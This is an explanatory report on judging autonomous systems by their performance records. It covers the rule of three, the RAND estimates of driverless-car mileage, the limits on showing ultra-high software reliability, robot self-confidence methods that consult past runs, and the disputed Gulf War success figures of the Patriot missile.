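# Judging autonomous systems by their past performance in similar situations

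## What a performance record is and what it can prove

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, missile batteries in automatic mode and language models that answer questions. People deciding whether to give such a system a task usually look at how it did on earlier ones. A system that has succeeded a thousand times is usually a safer choice than one with no history. How much safer depends on how many real chances to fail it had during those thousand tasks, and on how closely the next task resembles them.

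A performance record is the log of a system's past outcomes and the conditions in which they occurred. Exposure is the amount of operation in which an outcome could have occurred, and the choice of unit matters. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of flight-control computers, whose dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the risk better than a rate per hour. For the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, the natural unit is the demand, meaning an occasion when the system is needed. A year without an accident is almost no evidence about such a system if it was never needed that year.

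The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Judging whether a rate is good requires a benchmark, which is another rate to compare it with, such as that of human drivers on the same roads. Operating conditions are the places, weather, tasks and other circumstances in which the system works or is approved to work. Past and future situations are similar to the extent that they match in the features that affect whether the system succeeds. For a delivery robot, a wet floor probably matters and the colour of the parcel probably doesn't, though nobody can be sure in advance.

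Statistical confidence is different from trust, though everyday speech blurs the two. Confidence is a property of a calculation. A 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, would put the bound at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system in the case at hand. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) surveys research on how human supervisors decide, case by case, whether to accept a machine's recommendation. It points out that a supervisor who knows the machine scored 99 percent in testing still does not know whether the present case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong, or whether the case resembles the test cases at all. Some supervisors accept the machine's recommendation regardless and others override it at once, but neither habit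 changes the machine's failure rate.

### Efficacy and efficiency

Efficacy is how often a system completes the task its users set, or avoids the harm it must avoid. Efficiency is how much time, energy, money or human help it uses in doing so. Suppose a hospital compares two delivery robots. Robot A completes 98 of 100 trips and takes 30 minutes per trip. Robot B completes 90 of 100 and takes 15 minutes per trip.

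For clean linen, B has the better record. It delivers 90 loads in 25 hours of work, while A needs 50 hours to deliver 98, and a porter can fetch the loads that B leaves in a corridor. A is the better choice for a tissue sample that can't be taken again, since it loses 2 in 100 and B loses 10. If a ward needs a drug within 20 minutes, A's efficacy on that task is zero, whatever its general record.

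A less obvious case is an item that the hospital can easily replace and needs within half an hour, which gives B time for two attempts. If B's failures are independent, the chance that both attempts fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, and B beats A on efficacy as well. But if a locked door stopped the first trip, it will also stop the second, and B loses its advantage in efficacy.

A hundred trips are also too few to estimate either failure rate precisely. The standard exact calculation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 7 percent for A and 5 to 18 percent for B. The hospital can reasonably think that A fails less often, but it has little basis for saying by how much.

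### Three uses of the past

The simplest way to use a record is to divide the number of failures by the exposure and expect about the same rate in the future. This requires an accurate count of exposure and a future that resembles the past.

Replay means re-running a recorded situation with a different system in place of the original. For replay, the detail of the recording matters more than the exposure, because the engineer has to rebuild the scene. But other people in the scene reacted to the original system, and might have reacted differently to the new one.

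One crash is enough to prove that a fault exists, and investigators do not need to know how far the system has driven to find the cause. But a single crash does not give a crash rate, and once engineers have repaired the fault, the earlier crash count describes a system that is no longer in service.

### The rule of three

A failure rate is hard to project from a record with no failures. Zero failures divided by any amount of exposure gives zero, and hardly anyone believes the true rate is zero. Statisticians therefore look for the highest failure probability still compatible with the record.

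Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one trial, and suppose it has come through n trials without failing. If the trials are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of the run has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So

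p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

After n trips without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate per trip is about 3/n, which is 3 percent after 100 trips and 0.1 percent after 3,000. The numerator rises to about 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and falls to about 0.7 at 50 percent.

The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, provided their series included more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only a risk above 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory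 requirement and mentions that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

The oddity comes from treating an upper bound on the failure rate as an estimate of it. Two robots with clean records of 100 and 10,000 trips have bounds of 3 percent and 0.03 percent, but these differ only because the second robot has made more trips, so they don't show that it is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the point from a Bayesian position, in which an observer gives a claim a probability before seeing the evidence (the prior) and revises it afterwards (the posterior). The paper warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when someone uses it in a further prediction or decision, and recommends putting all the available knowledge into the prior and then using the whole posterior. That seems right when there is real prior knowledge.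 Without it, the rule of three is still useful for showing that a short clean record rules out only relatively high failure rates.

### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report of 2016 from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Their benchmark was the human one. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and wrote R for the probability of getting through a mile without a failure. The confidence C that n clean miles provide is then C = 1 − R^n, and solving for n gives

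n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95 percent and R at 1 minus 1.09 in 100 million, n comes to about 275 million miles. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the failure rate of 0.0000000109, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which then had 55 cars, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, less than 0.5 percent of the distance needed.

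The figure of 275 million miles is the best case, because it applies only if the cars kill nobody. With one death, the corresponding formula gives about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock also asked how much driving it would take to measure the death rate properly, or to show that the cars were safer than human drivers. The years in the table are again based on 100 cars driving nonstop.

| What the driving has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
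|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures on the way (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

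The middle row follows from the statistical uncertainty in a count of x failures, which is about the square root of x. The 95 percent margin, as a share of the count, is therefore 1.96/√x. A 20 percent margin requires 96 failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles.

In the bottom row, power is the probability that a test detects a real improvement. A fleet that was truly 20 percent safer than human drivers would have only a 50 percent chance of passing the test after 5 billion miles, and would need 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, it would need 215 billion miles for the same 80 percent chance.

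A few million incident-free miles can provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries, but not about deaths. So no one can check a claim that a car is "safer than a human driver" unless it specifies the kind of harm.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these totals optimistic because their calculations treat the human rate as a known constant. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. Drivers also leave many crashes unreported, so the actual human rate might be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about double the reported 190. A driverless car that logs every scrape would look unfairly bad compared with the reported rate. The human death rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

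Fleet size changes the picture a good deal. As Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, observed, 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks what takes 100 cars more than 12 years. The evidence then arrives only after somebody has allowed 10,000 cars onto the road. She concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test, and that standards which are too strict might prevent the test from ever happening. The argument has force, but it also means that the public carries the risk while the record accumulates. Regulators can soften this by letting fleets grow in steps, with the permitted exposure at each step in proportion to what the previous one ruled out. (Fleets have grown since 2016, and the mileage of the driverless-taxi company Waymo comes up later, with its crash record.)

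### The limit for very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic decades earlier, with a stricter requirement. Critical systems in civil airliners must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure from any one such system over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many of them.

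In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a very low failure rate by testing. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With one unit on test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 units at once would reduce that to 114 years, but budgets for expensive fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten.

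Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether removing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement could shorten the wait. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to about 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met an airliner's requirement. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take some 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps when inputs are rare. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take a little over a year. But a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second and has little speed to spare, so it can't be tested much faster than real time.

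Littlewood and Strigini came to the same limit by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate, the probability that a program with T clean hours behind it will run a further t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see the program run for a billion hours without failure, which would take more than 100,000 years.

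The way around this is to start with a strong prior, but much of the dispute is about how such a prior could be justified. Suppose a company's development method has produced ten products, all of which met the standard. For an observer who started out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that the next product also meets the standard is (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes. Here that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of falling short and is poor support for a claim about one failure in a billion hours. Even that figure depends on the eleventh product being similar to the other ten, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software.

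None of this shows that very reliable systems are impossible. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and years of service across many copies revealed this. A large outage followed on 15 January 1990.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers right or wrong could be trusted. They also explained that the strongest claim anyone can support depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence that the user wants, rejecting a common reading of their work that no one can ever support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable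 dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare as "so often wrong".

Some engineers would rather lower the reliability requirement than try to prove that software meets it. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that prior testing cannot give a low enough bound on the failure rate for avionics, and questions whether software needs to be that reliable. Designers can also add separate protection so that safety does not depend on a single program. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s took this approach and did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which a test laboratory can manage.

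### What the calculation assumes

All of these figures assume that the system in future operation is the same as the one in the record, that it will meet the same mix of situations, that the record includes every failure, and that the trials are independent, with the same chance of failure each time. In several of the cases that follow, at least one of these assumptions does not hold.

The longer a system takes to build up a record, the harder it is to keep the system unchanged. A fleet that needs 12.5 years to collect its miles will change its software many times in that period, and in principle each change starts a new record. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can reduce reliability by any amount. This report later covers methods for judging how much of the old record still applies after an update.

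A change in the mix of situations can invalidate a bound on the failure rate even when the system stays the same. For example, a robot might have made 300 trips without failure, all on dry floors, giving a bound of 1 percent. If a fifth of next month's trips cross wet floors, the record can't rule out failure on every one of them, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 21 percent. If 30 of the 300 trips had been on wet floors, the bound for wet floors would have been about 10 percent. The same problem applies to Kalra's 10,000 cars, because six weeks of summer driving include no snow.

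Medicine again has the clearest advice on recording failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking, for any report of zero events, how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a log catches only a share d of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n), so a log that misses 60 percent of failures makes the bound two and a half times as high. In test driving, a trained operator usually takes over before a crash, so the count of failures depends on the developers' judgment of what the car would have done.

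Independence is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose the robot made its 300 trips over ten days, 30 a day, and success depends entirely on conditions that stay fixed within each day, such as the lighting or a door that staff leave open. The record then holds only ten independent trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26 percent instead of 1 percent. The chance of failure may also drift while a system runs. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance per input and warned that testing gets harder without that assumption, because engineers would have to measure the rate separately for each stage of a mission. A thousand short tests could miss a fault that builds up over many hours of continuous running.

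## Robots that consult their own past results

In the examples so far, a person reads the record and decides whether to use the system. The system's own software can do part of this work. Before or during a job, it can look up how similar jobs went and hand over to a person if they went badly. Engineers call a robot's estimate of its own competence "machine self-confidence". This estimate is one or more numbers, which the software computes by comparing logged or predicted results with a standard that a person has set.

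### Five parts of the estimate

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) divides the estimate into five factors. Its framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, applies mainly to robots that plan with a Markov decision process, a model of the situations a robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each result. A program called a solver uses this model to work out a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The paper's running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while pursuers try to catch it.

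| Factor | Question about the truck |
|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software translate the supervisor's wishes into the right goals and rewards? |
| Model and data validity | Do the roads and the pursuers behave as the model predicts? |
| Solver quality | Is the approximate policy good enough for this task? |
| Expected outcome | If the model is right, how likely is an acceptable delivery? |
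| Historical performance and experience | How did this delivery, and others like it, turn out before? |

Model validity and historical performance are easy to confuse because both can be assessed from logs. A test of model validity checks, step by step, whether the truck's moves had the results the model predicted. Historical performance concerns how whole deliveries ended when the truck used its model and policy together. It can also draw on related tasks, such as deliveries of other goods, and on results from other trucks or companies.

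Suppose fuel becomes expensive, and the pursuers save it by either giving up after a fixed number of moves or waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's model includes neither behavior, and its designers may not have known about them. The scores for expected outcome and solver quality would stay the same, because both are calculated as if the model were correct. The logs of other trucks on the same roads could reveal the pursuers' new behavior.

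Israelsen and colleagues programmed and tested only two of the factors, expected outcome and solver quality. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) had already defined a measure of solver quality. The later experiments with this measure also show that a good record on one network can be a poor guide to performance on another, even when the truck, the pursuers and the task are of the same kind. A solver that searched ten moves ahead did about as well as a trusted reference solver on a network of 13 intersections, but far worse than the reference solver on a network of 45. On the larger network, a solver that looked only one move ahead scored better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead, possibly because a little foresight made the truck hesitate.

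The historical factor has only been described so far. In the framework, its standard would be a threshold for how much each kind of past experience should count, but Israelsen and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open. They say the factor should be low both for a truck on its first delivery and for a truck that has done badly on the same roads. A supervisor might give the new truck a trial run but keep the other one in the depot, so the software would have to report the amount of experience along with the score.

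Before the framework, Matthew Aitken, one of its co-authors, had proposed five components of machine self-confidence, including "past performance", according to *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018). *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) lists the other four as command interpretation, model validity, solver quality and outcome assessment, which are nearly the same as today's components.

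### A similarity-weighted success rate

The framework doesn't specify how much each past run should count, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose a delivery robot has crossed a yard 40 times. It succeeded in all 35 crossings on dry ground and in 3 of 5 on wet ground, and today the ground is wet.

A simple estimate starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure. This is a prior that treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The software then adds the real runs, each multiplied by a weight for its similarity to today:

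estimate = (1 + weighted successes) / (2 + weighted runs)

If all runs count equally, 38 successes in 40 runs give an estimate of 39/42, or 0.93. If a dry run counts one tenth as much as a wet one, the 35 dry successes count as 3.5, and the estimate is (1 + 3 + 3.5)/(2 + 5 + 3.5) = 7.5/10.5, or 0.71.

| Weight of a dry run | Estimated success rate on a wet day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
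| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.57 |

Every row uses the same log. If the owner requires a success rate of at least 0.8, the robot goes out only when a dry run counts for more than about 0.23 of a wet one. If the owner requires at least 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.66.

The log contains some evidence about the weight. If wet ground made no difference, the chance that both failures would fall among the five wet crossings would be 10 in 780, or 1.3 percent. So the ground probably matters, and equal weights are hard to defend. But this doesn't show whether a dry run should count for a tenth or a half. The 95 percent range for the success rate, based on the wet runs alone, is 0.22 to 0.88, which includes every row of the table except the first.

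An engineer would do better to ask what a dry crossing tests. It tests the map, the battery and the motors about as well as a wet crossing does, but it reveals almost nothing about whether the wheels grip on wet ground. If the two failures were skids, the dry runs deserve little weight. If the robot lost its way both times, they deserve more. With several hundred wet crossings, the engineer could also try out different weights and keep the one that best predicted runs left out of the calculation. Five are too few for that, and a robot that stays in whenever it rains will never collect more. (Researchers who reweight the crash rates of driverless cars face a similar choice, with far more data.)

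### Predicting a detector's mistakes from earlier drives

Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, had already built something close to a historical factor for the software that a driverless car uses to detect pedestrians in camera images. The car keeps logs, called performance records, that store the image, the location and a list of ones and zeros for each place along a route. The list has a one for each pedestrian the detector found and a zero for each pedestrian it missed or object it mistook for a pedestrian.

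The detector's answers have to be checked, but people can't label tens of thousands of images by hand. Gurău and colleagues instead used a second detector that works from a laser scanner, which is less sensitive to lighting changes than a camera. The resulting scores closely matched those from hand-made labels on a set of images with 3,627 pedestrians, though the laser detector also made mistakes. The car needs the laser only when building the record, and can use the record later without it.

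They tried two definitions of similarity. The simpler one counts every past observation within a set distance of the car's current position, regardless of weather or time of day. The other also requires a visual match. A navigation system compares the live image with images from earlier drives and picks those that share enough features with it to locate the car. On a night drive, this tends to select observations from other nights. In terms of the yard example, an observation has a weight of one if it passes the test and zero if it fails.

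As in the yard, the estimate starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure. The decision to drive or hand over then takes three steps.

1. The engineer sets a minimum success rate, for example 0.6. At any place where the true rate is at or below this, the detector counts as failing.
2. From the record, the software computes p, the probability that the detector is failing at this place.
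3. It compares the expected cost of driving, which is p times the cost of driving with a failing detector, with the expected cost of handing over, which is (1 − p) times the cost of troubling a person for nothing. The car takes the cheaper option.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the car hands over when p is above one half. If driving with a failing detector is three times as bad as the other mistake, it hands over when p is above one quarter. At a place with six correct detections and three errors, p is 0.38, so the car drives in the first case and hands over in the second. At a place with no record, p is 0.6, and the car hands over in both cases. But a single correct detection lowers p to 0.36, which is enough for the car to drive if the mistakes are equally bad. That seems too little evidence where pedestrians are concerned, and an engineer who agreed would have to raise the minimum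 rate or treat a wrong decision to drive as worse.

A car drove the same route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 kilometres and recording about 70,000 images. Gurău and colleagues predicted each drive from the other seven. They counted a mistake when the software offered to drive and the detector made any error in that image, or when the software declined and the detector made none. The table gives the results for two detectors, as percentages of images, with a minimum rate of 0.6 and both kinds of mistake weighted equally.

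| Detector | Similarity | Offered to drive | Offered wrongly | Declined wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) | Place | 6.6 | 1.4 | 51.4 |
| Support vector machine | Place and appearance | 41.3 | 12.4 | 27.7 |
| Neural network | Place | 16.6 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Neural network | Place and appearance | 32.7 | 14.1 | 30.7 |

The method that used place alone appears safer mainly because it seldom let the car drive. When Gurău and colleagues adjusted both methods so that the car drove itself for half of the route, the older detector's wrong offers came to 18.4 percent with place alone and 15.9 percent with appearance added. Adding appearance made less difference for the neural network, which they suspect already coped well with changes of light and weather.

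They report that both methods led to fewer mistakes than always driving or always handing over. At this setting the gain is modest. The figures imply that the older detector made at least one error in about 43 percent of images, so a car that always drove would have been wrong that often. A car using place and appearance would have made the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, and one using place alone 53 percent, which is worse than always driving without consulting the record.

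The share of images with a detection error is more encouraging when counting only those in which the car drove itself. Using both place and appearance reduced it from 43 percent to 30, and to 26 when a wrong offer was weighted three times as heavily as a wrong refusal. With that weighting, however, the car drove itself for only 24 percent of the route. An error in one image out of four is still a lot, though many of these errors would not have endangered anyone. For example, the neural network repeatedly mistook a bicycle rack for a pedestrian.

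The record was good at catching fixed causes of this kind, including tunnels, where the camera image goes too dark at the entrance and too bright at the exit. But the predictions changed often. In one setting of the neural network, the car went an average of one metre before the decision changed, and the longest stretch of correct decisions was 55 metres, or about four seconds at 30 miles per hour. Gurău and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to take back control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car. This is especially a problem for the more accurate method, which needs the live image and so can't give a warning far ahead. The record by place can mark the difficult stretches before the car sets off.

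### Checking assumptions

Place and appearance are indirect signs of what makes the software fail. In *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, Gautam, Whiting and colleagues tried to track the cause more directly. Any planning program relies on assumptions, for instance that the camera image has little noise or that the robot moves straight when told to. In their method, called assumption-alignment tracking, designers list these assumptions and write a small program to check each one. The robot then searches its log for moments when the checks gave similar results, even if those moments come from a different building.

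The test robot had to reach its charger in a simulated maze within a time limit, using an overhead camera. In 41 runs in each of four mazes, the researchers degraded the camera image and altered the speed or steering of the wheels. The more often the checks failed, the longer the robot took, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 depending on the maze.

Cao and colleagues, who developed the method further, turn the checks into a probability of success. The planner first estimates how much longer the robot would need if every assumption held. The software then finds the most similar moments in past runs (15 of them in the first version) and looks up how far the robot overran the planner's estimate each time. Suppose the robot is 20 seconds into a run with a limit of 220 seconds, and the planner estimates another 100. In a simplified example with three similar moments, the robot took 1.5, 1.8 and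 2.5 times as long as planned. These ratios give total times of 170, 200 and 270 seconds. Comparing them with the limit turns a measure of efficiency, the time taken, into one of efficacy, whether the robot arrives in time. The first two totals are within the limit. Closer matches get larger weights, so if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of arriving in time is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

Using its past experience of two mazes, the software could distinguish successful runs from failed ones early on in the other two. Predictions based only on the robot's progress took longer to become useful. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks on a table. They used 30 runs as the record and 30 as the test.

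The method did badly when conditions were unlike those in its logged runs. In one simulated run, the researchers damaged a wheel so that the robot drifted at least twice as strongly as in any logged run. The checks detected the fault, but the software kept predicting success for some time. In a run with the arm, a person moved each block away just before the arm could grasp it. The check for a stationary world did not work properly, and no logged run resembled this one. The predictor that used only the assumption checks forecast success for the full minute that this continued, while a predictor based on progress detected the problem after 30 to 40 seconds.

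The fault is partly in the arithmetic, because the software rescales the weights so that they always add up to one. As a result, 15 poor matches can produce as definite a forecast as 15 good ones. With the formula for the yard, however, the weights are all small if no past run resembles today's, and the estimate moves back towards one half, where it started. Cao and colleagues suggest that later versions should check whether the robot has experienced conditions like the present ones.

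Israelsen and colleagues object more broadly to tracking assumptions. They argue that nobody can list all the assumptions for a complicated robot, and that the checks could need more computing than the planning itself. A broken assumption may also change the odds of success without ruling it out. Assumption-alignment tracking reasonably addresses the last point by learning from past runs how much a given pattern of broken assumptions slows the robot down. The objection about the added work is stronger. Gautam and colleagues needed about 1,100 lines of code to make their robot navigate and over 2,700 to make it assess itself. But they found that a well-chosen subset of the checks, such as those on the camera, worked nearly as well as the full set.

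### What people do with the record

In many settings a person still decides whether to send the robot out, and the decision may depend on how the software presents its past results. Cancro and colleagues distinguish two kinds of information. Historic performance is an aggregate, such as how many times out of ten the machine was right in similar cases, and is meant to help a person decide whether to use the machine in this situation. Case-based information is meant to help the person understand how the machine dealt with something similar. It consists of individual past cases, usually the one most like the present case and sometimes also the closest one in which the machine gave a different answer.

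For the robot in the yard, a screen could display 38 successes in 40 crossings, 3 in 5 on wet ground, or the logs of the two failures. The first figure is accurate and would probably lead a supervisor to send the robot out in the rain. From the logs, the supervisor might learn something no success rate includes, that both failures happened beside a blocked drain which a caretaker has since cleared. But a supervisor who has just watched two failures may forget that they are few out of 40 crossings, or that they are many out of 5 on wet ground.

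Studies of whether such information helps are hard to compare, partly because they use the word "confidence" to mean different things. Cancro and colleagues quote two of them. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used it to mean the machine's past success rate, and found that it affected people's trust in the machine while explanations did not seem to. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) used it to mean how closely the present case matched the machine's training data, and found that this information can improve trust calibration, which means bringing a person's trust into line with what the machine deserves. Only the first result is about a performance record, and it concerns whether trust changed, not whether people relied on the machine at the right times.

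In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Israelsen and Ahmed discuss, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match it. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore want designers to target users' behaviour, such as which tasks they give the machine and when they take over.

People can trust an autonomous system too much or too little. Operators of the Patriot missile system accepted its recommendation and shot down a British jet. Cancro and colleagues also cite an estimate that American judges could have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9 percent, with no rise in crime, if they had followed a program's predictions of who would fail to appear in court. A fair test of a display for the yard robot would include both wet and dry days, and would count how often supervisors sent the robot out when it could cross and kept it in when it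 could not. If the display made them more willing to send it out whatever the weather, they would lose fewer deliveries on dry days and more on wet ones.

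## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot, whose operators shot down the British jet, is a mobile air-defence system that the US Army designed to stop Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles over Europe. In the late 1980s the Army adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles. A battery has a ground radar, a control station with a computer, and usually eight launchers. It was first used against ballistic missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, when about 80 of Iraq's modified Scud missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia.

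Operators tell the software what kinds of object to intercept. The computer checks whether an object on the radar moves like one of them and is within range. If so, the battery fires in automatic mode unless an operator intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve the launch. The interceptor explodes near its target and sprays metal pellets, which can destroy a warhead only from within about 5 to 10 metres, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists.

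### What counted as a success

The Army sorted the outcomes into three classes, which Hildreth (1992) described to Congress in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*. A "warhead kill" meant that the Patriot made the warhead explode or burn in the air, or turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant that the Patriot pushed the Scud off course and the Scud did no significant damage in the defended area. "No kill" meant a full explosion on the ground with significant damage. The Army counted warhead kills and mission kills as successes.

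A Scud that the Patriot misses and that explodes in empty desert fits none of these classes. The Army also counted only damage from warheads, although it had said that a Scud's falling fuel tank could do significant damage by itself. In *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, Davis (1992) reported that an Israeli assessment was stricter and treated any explosion on the ground as a failure. If a Patriot knocked a Scud off course and it exploded in a field outside the defended area, the Americans could count a success and the Israelis a failure.

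The success rate was calculated per engagement, meaning the launch of one or more Patriots at a Scud. There were about 44 engagements, but crews fired 158 Patriots. At least 45 percent of the Patriots were fired at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992). The Scuds tended to break up as they fell, which made it hard to distinguish the warhead from the pieces on radar. Shots at false targets did not lower the success rate, because there was no Scud to stop.

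The Army's deputy project manager told GAO that the number of Patriots fired had no bearing on effectiveness. Davis reasonably disagreed, because a battery can run out of missiles. Crews fired about six Patriots for each success if 26 of the 44 engagements succeeded, as the Army's final figure implies, or about 40 if only four did.

### From 96 percent to 9 percent

On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it engaged. By the time the Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) cited the claim 19 months later, the Army had lowered its figures several times.

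| Date | Who gave the figure | Share of engagements |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | Army | 96 percent successful |
| May 1991 | Army | 69 percent successful |
| December 1991 | Army | Over 80 percent successful in Saudi Arabia, over 50 percent in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | 59 percent successful (over 70 in Saudi Arabia, over 40 in Israel) |
| April 1992 | Army | 52 percent with the warhead destroyed, 25 percent with high confidence |
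| September 1992 | GAO | About 9 percent with strong evidence of a destroyed warhead |

The fall from 59 percent to 9 percent is partly due to a change of definition, since the lower figure covers only warheads and only well-documented cases. The deputy project manager explained that "high confidence" meant the scorers were surer of these outcomes than of the others, given the limited data, not that they were certain.

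The Army had high confidence in about 11 warhead kills. The GAO report *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), published five months after the testimony of the same name, found strong evidence for about four. That evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply amid debris after an interception. For the other seven or so, the evidence was that a Patriot had come close to the Scud, or that nobody had reported damage on the ground.

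Nine percent is therefore the share of engagements in which someone could show that the Patriot had probably destroyed the warhead, not an estimate of how often the system worked. The House committee accepted that the true share might be higher. Hildreth, who reviewed an earlier version of the Army's assessment, had found at least one claimed kill with credible data at every stage from launch to impact, but no others.

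### The missing records

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Israelis attached recorders to a few units late in the war. On units without recorders, an operator who wanted a printout of a Scud's track had to press a button during the attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed.

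The Patriot computer's count of kills was unreliable. The computer displayed a "probable kill" when an interceptor detonated near the target's expected position. But the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance required to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still display a probable kill. On the first day of Patriot operations in Israel, batteries reported hits on missiles that flew on and exploded on the ground.

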